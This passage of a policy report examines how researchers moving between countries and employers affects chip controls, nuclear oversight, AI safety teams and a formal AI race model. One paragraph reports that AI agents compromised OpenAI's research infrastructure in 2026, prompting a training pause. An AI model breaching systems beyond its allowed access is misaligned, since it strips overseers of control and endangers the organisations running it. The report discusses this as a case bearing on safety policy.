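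The US rule of October 2022 bars "US persons" from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China without a licence. The term includes citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world. The rule applies to technical support for production, so an American can still do clerical work for a Chinese chipmaker.

Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Chinese company Yangtze Memory reportedly asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. But Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, seems to have kept his job by changing his citizenship. AMEC had listed him as American, but its 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese.

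In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced SMIC chip, so the rule evidently did not stop Chinese progress. The rule may have slowed that progress, but the United States restricted chipmaking equipment at the same time, so the effect of losing the Americans is very hard to isolate.

### Rehman's plan to preserve, capture and target talent

In January 2025, Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, proposed going further by banning US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies, to "preserve" American talent. He thinks it makes little sense to restrict chip exports to China while Chinese companies recruit American engineers. He compares US citizens who take such jobs with the retired Western fighter pilots who trained China's air force.

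To "capture" foreign talent, Rehman proposes giving permanent residence to everyone who earns a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from an accredited American university. Selected AI scientists could also bring their extended families, so that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could not threaten relatives left behind.

The United States would "target" talent by drawing scientists away from its rivals. Rehman thinks it missed a chance to do this after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when more than 100,000 information technology specialists left Russia. Most went to neighbouring countries because they could not get Western visas, and Russia has since attracted many back with draft deferments and cheap mortgages. He writes that American officials might have to reconsider capturing or even killing scientists if a rival were clearly winning the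 race to a decisive technology.

Chip controls cannot stop a senior researcher from taking years of judgement from Google to ByteDance, but the proposed ban would stop some such moves. As Rehman words it, however, the ban would cover every American at a Chinese AI company, including advertising salespeople in California. It would not cover Chinese citizens in American laboratories, who are among the people those companies are most likely to recruit.

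The ban also conflicts with Rehman's plan to capture talent. Chinese researchers who became American citizens would lose the right to work for much of China's AI industry, which gives them a reason not to naturalise. Rehman would also require Chinese- and Russian-born AI scientists to pass "draconian" naturalisation and security checks before they could stay, which would deter some of the people he wants to attract. His family policy would do little for a Chinese scientist whose spouse cannot get permission to travel.

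A licence requirement for specific work on the most sensitive models would avoid many of these problems, although officials would have to define that work clearly. The Australian Institute of International Affairs advises democracies against copying China's controls and prefers better funding and carefully designed research security. Better funding would help universities, but they would still be unlikely to match what companies pay their leading AI researchers.

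### What Soviet controls achieved

The Soviet Union's experience suggests that a scientist who is barred from leaving can stay productive, but only if the government provides good work. In 1934 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who had spent 13 years at Cambridge, visited the Soviet Union and officials refused to let him leave. The government bought his Cambridge equipment and built him an institute in Moscow, where he did the work on liquid helium that won him a Nobel Prize. In 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the atomic bomb, but he quarrelled with Beria and soon left.

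In 1932 the Soviet physicist George Gamow and his wife tried to cross the Black Sea to Turkey in a kayak, but bad weather drove them back. The next year he got permission to attend a conference in Brussels, insisted on taking his wife and never returned. In Washington he recruited Edward Teller, who later helped prompt Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Gamow might have stayed in the Soviet Union if it had strictly enforced a rule against spouses travelling abroad together.

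From the 1970s the Soviet Union let some Jews emigrate but often refused scientists who had worked with secrets. Many lost their jobs as soon as they applied. Alexander Lerner, an expert on automatic control, applied in 1971 and could not leave until 1988. Such refusals kept scientists from working for other countries, but the Soviet Union largely lost their work too.

The controls seem to have kept knowledge from rivals. Ina Ganguli, who studied the Soros grants, also found that American scientists cited Soviet papers more after their authors moved to the United States. Even published work apparently spread better when its authors could explain it.

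It is harder to say how much isolation hurt Soviet science. Soviet mathematicians remained among the world's best with little foreign contact, but mathematics needs hardly any equipment. Research on the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries, found that those who had relied most on foreign work published less afterwards. AI researchers in China can still read foreign papers online, so a travel ban should hurt their work less. They would mainly lose conversations about failed experiments and unpublished results.

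### Whether China's controls will backfire

We don't yet have good evidence on whether China's controls have made researchers leave early or stopped others from returning. Bloomberg suggests that staff with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, but this is a prediction. The 2025 NeurIPS data are too early to test it, because researchers submitted those papers in May, only about two months after the first reports about DeepSeek employees' passports.

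Restrictions on leaving may discourage researchers abroad from returning. By City AM's figures, roughly ten in every 100 Chinese-origin researchers had studied abroad and come back. If no such researchers returned in future, the share working in China would fall from about 70 percent to 60 percent. The real effect would surely be much smaller, because most returnees will never be senior enough to face these restrictions.

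However, even a small effect on young people could cancel out the gain from a ban. Suppose China restricts 1,000 senior researchers, of whom ten would otherwise leave each year, and 2,000 graduates enter the field each year. If the ban persuaded just one graduate in 200 to move abroad for good, it would drive away ten people a year, as many as it kept. The ten senior researchers know much more than the ten graduates, so the ban could still be worthwhile for a few years, but some of those graduates would later have become senior researchers.

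The ban also protects fewer secrets than it might seem, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and lets anyone download its models. The judgement and future work of its staff are probably worth more to China than the secrets they could take abroad. Good pay and ample computing power might keep many of them in China without a ban, just as the redirection programmes paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home.

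If China keeps the controls, it could reduce the harm by publishing who is covered and setting an end date for each restriction. Students could then see what freedom they would give up by joining DeepSeek, and researchers abroad could judge whether it was safe to visit home.

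## Staff losses among regulators and safety researchers

Brain drain can happen within a country when the people who check dangerous work leave their jobs. A reactor inspector may retire early or take a better-paid job with a reactor company. An AI safety researcher may resign in protest or move to a team that builds models. These departures leave fewer people checking a technology while others continue to build it.

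### Why overseers run short of people

Governments usually pay less than the industries they oversee. Most US federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, while leading AI companies have offered some researchers many times that. In nuclear weapons work, the government also competes with its own contractors. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American stockpile, has fewer than 2,000 employees and pays contractors to run its laboratories and factories. *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, cites a study that found the NNSA and the Defense Department competing with industry, those contractors and each other for the same recruits.

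Government hiring is also slow, partly because many recruits need a security clearance. McAllister recommends starting intern applications very early and finding unclassified work for interns. A hiring freeze shuts out even applicants willing to wait.

Experienced staff are the hardest to replace. More than half the people at the NNSA and its sites have been at their location for less than five years, and about 18 percent can already retire. Parts of the nuclear workforce have many beginners and many people close to retirement but few in between, so there may soon be nobody to teach the beginners. Similarly, the Air Force often moves the people who guard its nuclear weapons to other work before they have trained their successors, and sergeants end up learning the job alongside the recruits they are supposed to teach.

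An understaffed agency has to rely more on what the organisations it oversees choose to tell it. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), the NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees overseeing more than 55,000 contractors, or roughly 31 contractors each. By 2026 it had 1,755 employees and about 70,000 contractors, or 40 each. Many of those employees handle budgets and contracts, so the number of contractors per inspector must be much higher.

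### The nuclear agencies since 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze federal hiring. His administration then offered most federal employees "deferred resignation", which meant paid leave until an agreed departure date. Three nuclear agencies have since lost a good part of their staff.

| Agency | Period | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil reactors | July 2024 to June 2026 | Net loss of about 500 |
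| NNSA | Late 2024 to early 2026 | 1,991 to 1,755 (down 12%) |
| Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office | Fiscal years 2023 to 2025 | 1,272 to 856 (down 33%) |

The NNSA's best-known staff losses were mostly temporary. In February 2025 the government dismissed some of its employees, many of them recent hires, and called most of them back within days. Officials had trouble reaching some of the dismissed employees, who had lost access to their work email. McAllister puts the number of dismissals at about 350, although the Energy Department said at the time that it was fewer than 50.

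McAllister also wrote in March 2026 that the cuts made that year had no lasting effect on the NNSA. Her report is useful on why people leave, which she studied through 17 interviews and a roundtable, but the NNSA paid for it, and later figures contradict her claim about the cuts. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, found that the agency had 236 fewer employees than at its peak, mostly because people retired or resigned and it hired very few replacements.

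Although the freeze exempted national security posts, the NNSA hired 35 people over four quarters while 256 left, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), which covers GAO's full report. This net loss of 221 exceeded the agency's net gain of 129 in the preceding years. Of those who left, 112 had taken deferred resignation, even though that offer was also supposed to exclude national security positions. The number of employees in mission-critical occupations, such as nuclear engineering, fell by 13.6 percent.

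Lack of money does not seem to explain this. The NNSA's budget for federal salaries and expenses rose from $475 million to $525 million, and the administration requested $577.1 million for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The agency had concluded in one of its studies that it would need 2,369 full-time staff by 2026, about a third more than it has.

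In response to staff losses, the NNSA scaled back some of its oversight of nuclear material security, as Newhouse reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (2026). One field office lost about 40 percent of the staff who did this work. Officials hope AI will make the remaining employees more efficient, but they told GAO that a lack of expertise and the rules for classified work limit its use.

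The NRC has lost more than a sixth of its roughly 2,800 employees, mostly to voluntary retirement, and it expects many more applications for new types of reactor. In 2024 Congress let it hire some people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, by July 2026 the agency had given $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. NRC officials said they first needed to finish a tool for working out which staff they lacked, but they have delayed it several times.

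An NRC official says AI is already shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If so, the commission may need fewer people for paperwork. But faster reviews may be less careful, and software cannot walk through a plant to check for leaking valves.

The cleanup office, which deals with radioactive waste from weapons production, has lost the largest share of its staff. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 20* reports that 312 of the 409 people who left in fiscal year 2025 took deferred resignation. The office had said in 2023 that it needed 1,515 employees, so 45 percent of its posts were vacant by the end of fiscal year 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026) reports that the office now proposes a staff of 950. With that target,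 its 856 employees would leave 10 percent of posts vacant. Vacancy rates can therefore fall without any hiring, so headcounts are a more reliable measure of staff losses.

### Keeping weapons skills without nuclear tests

The weapons laboratories went through a similar decline in the 1990s. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Between 1993 and 1996 Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers, while more than 400 left. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned in 1995 that designers' tacit knowledge might die out with the people who had done the testing.

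The government replaced nuclear tests with a programme called stockpile stewardship, in which scientists study ageing weapons using computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*. The money paid for the world's most powerful laser, at Livermore, and for a machine at Los Alamos that takes X-ray images of imploding mock weapons. The experiments produce data and give young designers a chance to make predictions and find out when they are wrong, as nuclear tests once did.

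The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos studying its staff. Her *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) describes three ways the weapons laboratories tried to preserve what their veterans knew: they archived drawings, memos and computer files, interviewed experts whose knowledge seemed unique, and set up formal training. Novice engineers toured the Nevada test site with people who had worked there. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, also collects parts from old weapons so that engineers can handle and examine them.

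McNamara thinks archiving rests on a misleading idea of knowledge as a commodity that people can store and hand over. Hundreds of people each knew their own part of conducting a nuclear test, but no one knew all of it. Newcomers learned by taking on a little more responsibility with each test. McNamara's view is close to Sims's. A senior designer told her that tests had also shown which designers were good, and asked, "Now who certifies the experts?"

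Nearly fifteen years after the last nuclear test, McNamara found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", even though many of the most experienced designers had gone. Los Alamos has since grown to a record 17,273 staff, according to Time, compared with fewer than 12,500 in the mid-1990s. This suggests that a laboratory can survive losing a generation of experts if it has plenty of money and gives their successors real work. It does not show that the new designers are as good as the old ones, because their judgement has never been tested with a nuclear explosion.

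### What happened to Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the material in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled most of the equipment. In 2000 the NNSA began planning to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. By then it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

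The NNSA knew this was a serious risk. It planned to build a new plant two years early so that staff could relearn the process, to practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute in case they failed. But the new plant opened about a year late, the agency moved money away from the pilot plant, and it dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the production problems cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

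The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that the case shows bad management rather than a lack of expertise. An NNSA spokesman also denied that the agency had lost crucial skills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. GAO's account supports the criticism of management, since the plan might well have worked if the NNSA had followed it, but the agency needed the plan only because the people and records were gone.

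Los Alamos later explained the technical problem in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. A raw material used in the 1980s had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and a modern cleaning process removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect archive of their knowledge would not have explained the problem. Keeping the old plant running might have prevented it, or at least revealed it sooner after the cleaning process changed.

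The NNSA eventually made Fogbank again, so the loss of the capability caused delay and expense but was not permanent. This fits the evidence from bomb programmes abroad, where a lack of experienced people usually delayed determined states.

### Government AI testers and universities

Nuclear regulators are losing staff, while governments have only just started to hire people who can test frontier AI. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, including several senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British government but low for a leading AI company.

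The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less money, up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it tests. That month the press reported that its parent agency was about to dismiss about 500 recent hires, which would have badly damaged the centre, but the eventual cuts were much smaller. There are few public figures on how many people either body has lost since.

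Both bodies also depend on voluntary agreements with the companies they examine, because no American or British law requires a company to hand over a frontier model for testing. A tester who knows a model well is an obvious recruit for its developer. But governments benefit when people move the other way, because someone who has trained frontier models knows where to look for problems.

Universities could supply independent experts, but they are losing them too. Stanford's annual AI Index reports that in 2011 about 41 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry and about 42 percent into academia. In 2022, 71 percent went into industry and 20 percent into academia. Around 1 percent joined governments.

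The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found more than 200 cases of AI professors leaving North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups, which suggests that they lost knowledge as well as teaching hours when the professors left. Nobody seems to have measured whether those students also did less safety research.

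These moves have some benefit for safety, because a company's own researchers can study unreleased models and fix the problems they find, which a professor usually cannot do. But researchers who move lose a professor's freedom to publish a damaging result without an employer's permission.

### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety staff have been leaving OpenAI in large numbers since at least 2024. That May, the company dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the risks of very advanced AI had left. Leike stayed in the field, joining Anthropic to do similar work.

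The departures of 2026 were more public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

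On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job.

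Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a fair rule against sharing certain information and still enforce it more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what they had permission to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

Whatever the reason for the firings, they may affect many more people than the three researchers who lost their jobs. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff become afraid to talk to outside evaluators, those evaluators will know less about the models, even if OpenAI replaces all three.

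### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October, the day before OpenAI announced the firings, deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Supporters of leaving can argue that safety-minded staff lend a company their skill and reputation, which help it recruit and reassure governments. Someone who gives up a very large salary is also easier to believe than someone who complains and stays.

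The usual argument against resigning is that the remaining staff will care less about safety. Suppose a company has 50 people on its safety team, and 30 of them would object to releasing a dangerous model. If 20 of the 30 resign and the company hires 20 replacements, of whom a quarter would object, the number of objectors falls to 15. This is a serious loss if managers listen to objections. If managers ignore them, the loss makes little difference to the release, and the 20 who left may do more good elsewhere.

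The disagreement is therefore largely about how much influence safety staff have, which outsiders can rarely see. A company may quietly delay a model because an employee objected, or it may praise the employee's work and release the model anyway. Staff may also overestimate their influence, since believing in it gives them a good reason to keep a well-paid and interesting job.

Researchers who stay at AI companies can still speak out about the risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent within a decade, though he considers current models low-risk. The effect of a departure also depends on the person's work. Losing someone who makes models more capable may slow a company down a little, whereas losing someone who tests them may just lead to less testing.

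Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Liverpool in 1939, joined the bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb's development. American security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not persuade anyone to follow him. The United States tested the bomb less than seven months after he left. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues had stayed because of scientific curiosity, some because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with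 Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

The scientists who stayed also failed to prevent the bomb's use, though some appealed to the government. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck, a refugee from Germany, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before attacking a city. The following month about 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard.

Rotblat had more influence later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. Leaving the Manhattan Project surely helped his reputation, but several physicists who stayed at Los Alamos, including Hans Bethe, also became effective advocates of arms control.

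Rotblat left because the rival he feared had dropped out, whereas an AI researcher who resigns today knows that other companies will carry on. But the AI researcher can usually explain the decision in public, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement, and has more places to go than Rotblat did. Someone who leaves OpenAI for the AI Security Institute helps to fill one of the gaps in government, unlike someone who joins a rival company's model-building team.

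### Whether staff losses make accidents more likely

The most direct evidence comes from the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office. In July 2024, GAO reported that, according to the department's own assessments, understaffing and poor workforce management there had caused delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. These accidents happened before the 2025 departures, and the finding does not separate the effects of understaffing from those of poor management.

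The office's shortage of on-site safety representatives, the people most likely to notice danger, has since worsened. By May 2026, 44 percent of these posts were vacant, according to Government Executive (2026). Los Alamos had one representative left, and the Carlsbad office in New Mexico had none. The Carlsbad office oversees an underground waste store where a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in 2014 and released radioactive material. The store stopped taking waste for about three years, and investigators listed weak oversight by the Carlsbad office among the causes.

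Research on ordinary workplaces gives better evidence that inspectors prevent harm. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied dangerous industries in California, where the state chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Injuries fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces compared with similar uninspected ones. Because the choice was random, the inspections probably caused the fall. But the study covered common injuries, and an agency with fewer inspectors might still protect people reasonably well if it sent them to the most dangerous places.

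The effect on rare disasters is much harder to measure. Suppose a field office loses 40 percent of its security staff and has no serious breach in the next two years. If breaches happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in two years is e⁻²ʳ, which is above 5 percent for any r below about 1.5. Two years without a breach are therefore compatible with an average of more than one serious breach a year, an alarming rate for nuclear material.

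There seems to be no good evidence on whether staff departures make AI models less safe. Companies change their models, tests and staff at the same time, so if a new model behaves worse, outsiders cannot tell whether the departures contributed. Poor safety may also cause resignations, and the two would then occur together even if the people who left could not have changed anything. Companies could make the question easier to study by publishing how many people test each model, how long they have to test it and how often their objections delay a release.

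## How the movement of researchers affects an AI race

Careful testing takes time, and a company with a large lead can spend more time on it than one that expects a rival to overtake it next month. Researchers who change employers change the size of these leads, so they may affect how safely companies build AI as well as which company builds it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the link between leads and safety mathematically. The model has teams rather than individual researchers, but it is simple enough to work through by hand and to extend to researchers who move.

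### A model of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

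In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Complete safety takes one point off that capability, so skill mostly decides the race when µ is large. When µ is small, a weak team can win by neglecting safety.

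Each team then picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium). The result depends on what the teams know. In the table, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's lead over the second-place team. Safety never exceeds 1.

| What teams know about capability | Safety they choose | Chance of disaster, low µ | Chance of disaster, high µ |
|---|---|---|---|
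| Nothing, even about themselves | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0, from µ = en |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ], from µ = en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's | Δ/e, for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ], from µ = e |

The leader's safety in the last row is the highest level at which the second team has no reason to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile when s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e.

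Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | They know their own capability | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk falls when skill matters more and when the teams dislike each other less. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

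In most versions of the model, researchers therefore add to the risk of disaster when they leave to found a company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. For example, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 53 percent when enmity is 1, µ is 2 and the teams have full information.

More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about how far along any team is, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to neglect safety. If this is right, researchers who carry news of progress between companies make the race more dangerous even when they don't change the lead. But the model assumes that teams know the odds, which real governments have to guess. The United States, for example, raced to build a bomb before Germany while knowing very little about the German project.

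### When ten researchers change sides

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.6 for the leader and 1.2 for the laggard. Suppose also that enmity is 0.8 and that each researcher adds 0.01 to the capability of the team that employs them. The lead is 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

| | Leader | Laggard | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
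| Nobody moves | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Ten move from laggard to leader | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Ten move from leader to laggard | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

This example takes from Armstrong and colleagues only how the lead and the enmity determine the leader's safety, and how that safety determines the chance of disaster. The numbers for the capabilities, the enmity and the value of a researcher are invented for illustration. The example also assumes that one team loses exactly what the other gains, which is often wrong because the colleagues who stay keep what they know. If the leader's remaining staff fully made up for the ten departures, the lead would shrink only to 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 63 percent instead of 75.

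In the model, the leader's safety also depends only on the gap between first and second place. The closest rivals of the leading American AI companies are mostly other American AI companies. If a researcher leaves the second-placed company for a Chinese company in fifth place, the gap grows, so safety would improve under the model. A government that thinks of each country as a single team would see the same move as a loss.

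### Whether a lead makes the leader careful

The leader in the model always uses its lead to improve safety, because it gains nothing by winning more easily. A real company could instead use the extra time to widen its lead or sell more products. If the leader in the example kept its safety at 0.5 after hiring the ten researchers, the chance of disaster would stay at 50 percent. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because its leaders kept working at full speed after they learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb.

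OpenAI has shown some signs of caution. On 20 July 2026 it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It kept reinforcement learning paused for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones, so the pause equalled about a sixth of that gap. But any company would have reason to stop after such a breach, however small its lead, so the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without a breach.

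In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His call for rules suggests that he does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

A wide lead can also make the trailing team more reckless. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a more complex race model in which a team that is far behind and hates the leader may abandon safety, because a gamble is its only chance of winning. In a closer race, it could hope to win without gambling. If they are right, drawing researchers away from a rival could sometimes raise the risk. In both models, enmity between the teams makes the race more dangerous.

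Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race ends when the first AI appears. In reality, the slower team would probably carry on and could cause a disaster a few months later. The leader's caution would then help only if the leader used those months to build defences or negotiate an agreement.

### When a restriction looks like preparation for conflict

Enmity is fixed in the model, but a policy that changes who works where can also change how much the two sides distrust each other. Suppose a policy in the example moves five researchers from the laggard to the leader, which widens the lead from 0.4 to 0.5, but also raises enmity from 0.8 to 1. The leader's safety was 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 before the policy, and it is still 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 afterward.

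Governments have often read a rival's secrecy as a sign of what it was planning. In his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Einstein pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission. He wrote to Stalin that this probably meant the two countries' physicists were working on a bomb, and he was right. If an AI company's best researchers suddenly stopped publishing and travelling, that might cause similar alarm, even if the company had not made a breakthrough.

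Governments have also responded to restrictions on their citizens abroad with similar restrictions. In January 1955 the United States closed about a quarter of its territory to Soviet visitors in response to closed areas in the Soviet Union. In March 2020 it cut the number of Chinese citizens who could work in America for China's state media from about 160 to 100. About two weeks later China expelled at least 13 American journalists.

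The clearest case in AI of a backlash against a restriction involves NeurIPS, the conference whose authors the talent studies count. In March 2026 its organisers announced that they could not handle papers from organisations under American sanctions, and linked to a list that covered several large Chinese technology companies. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count their 2026 NeurIPS papers when assessing them for funding. The organisers apologised, said they had linked to the wrong list by mistake and narrowed the rule. The dispute arose from a private foundation's mistake, which shows how quickly such a rule can provoke a response even when no government intended it.

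China's travel controls on AI researchers seem to be aimed mainly at keeping secrets and skilled people in the country, so they are less clearly retaliation. But distrust of the United States may also have been a reason for them. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese officials feared the United States might detain Chinese executives and use them as bargaining chips, as they believed it had done with a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018.

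Simon argues that exclusion makes China more self-reliant and harder to observe. This conflicts with the race model, in which teams are safer when they can't observe each other. Simon seems closer to the truth about governments, which tend to assume the worst about what they can't see.

Sweden's early computer industry gives some support to the point about self-reliance. Sweden planned to buy American computers, but in 1948 the US State Department signalled tight export controls. Sweden then built its own, and in 1953 it briefly owned the fastest computer in the world, according to *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025). When the United States relaxed the controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM helped to destroy the Swedish industry. These controls applied to machines rather than people, and American policy was not aimed at Sweden in particular, so nobody had much reason to retaliate.

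### Scientists as channels for safety and trust

Armstrong and colleagues treat researchers' skill only as a way to win the race. Scientists who know people on both sides can also spread safety methods and help governments trust each other.

James Franck joined the Manhattan Project on the condition that he could give senior officials his views on the bomb's use. His committee's report asked for a demonstration of the bomb and correctly warned of an arms race in which the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. But an official panel of four physicists, including Enrico Fermi, told the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and Franck's report did not change the decision.

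The Pugwash meetings are better evidence that such contacts can help. The first, in 1957, brought together 22 scientists, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China, Zhou Peiyuan, who had earned his doctorate at Caltech. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to check for secret underground nuclear tests. Governments could not agree on inspections, so the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, but the discussions had narrowed the technical dispute. From 1964 American scientists also used the meetings to argue that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet participants were sceptical at first, but the two countries limited such defences by treaty in 1972. Both governments also wanted to save money, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed.

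The Pugwash conferences could not keep scientists from different countries talking when a government wanted them to stop. Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960 and stayed away for about 25 years, during which China built its nuclear arsenal.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. At the meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two of the leading Chinese participants had made careers in America. Andrew Yao taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004, and Zhang Ya-Qin worked at Microsoft for many years. American officials usually count such returns as a loss, but the scientists who returned were some of the most useful members of these meetings. The red lines are not binding,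 and the American and Chinese governments have done much less. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

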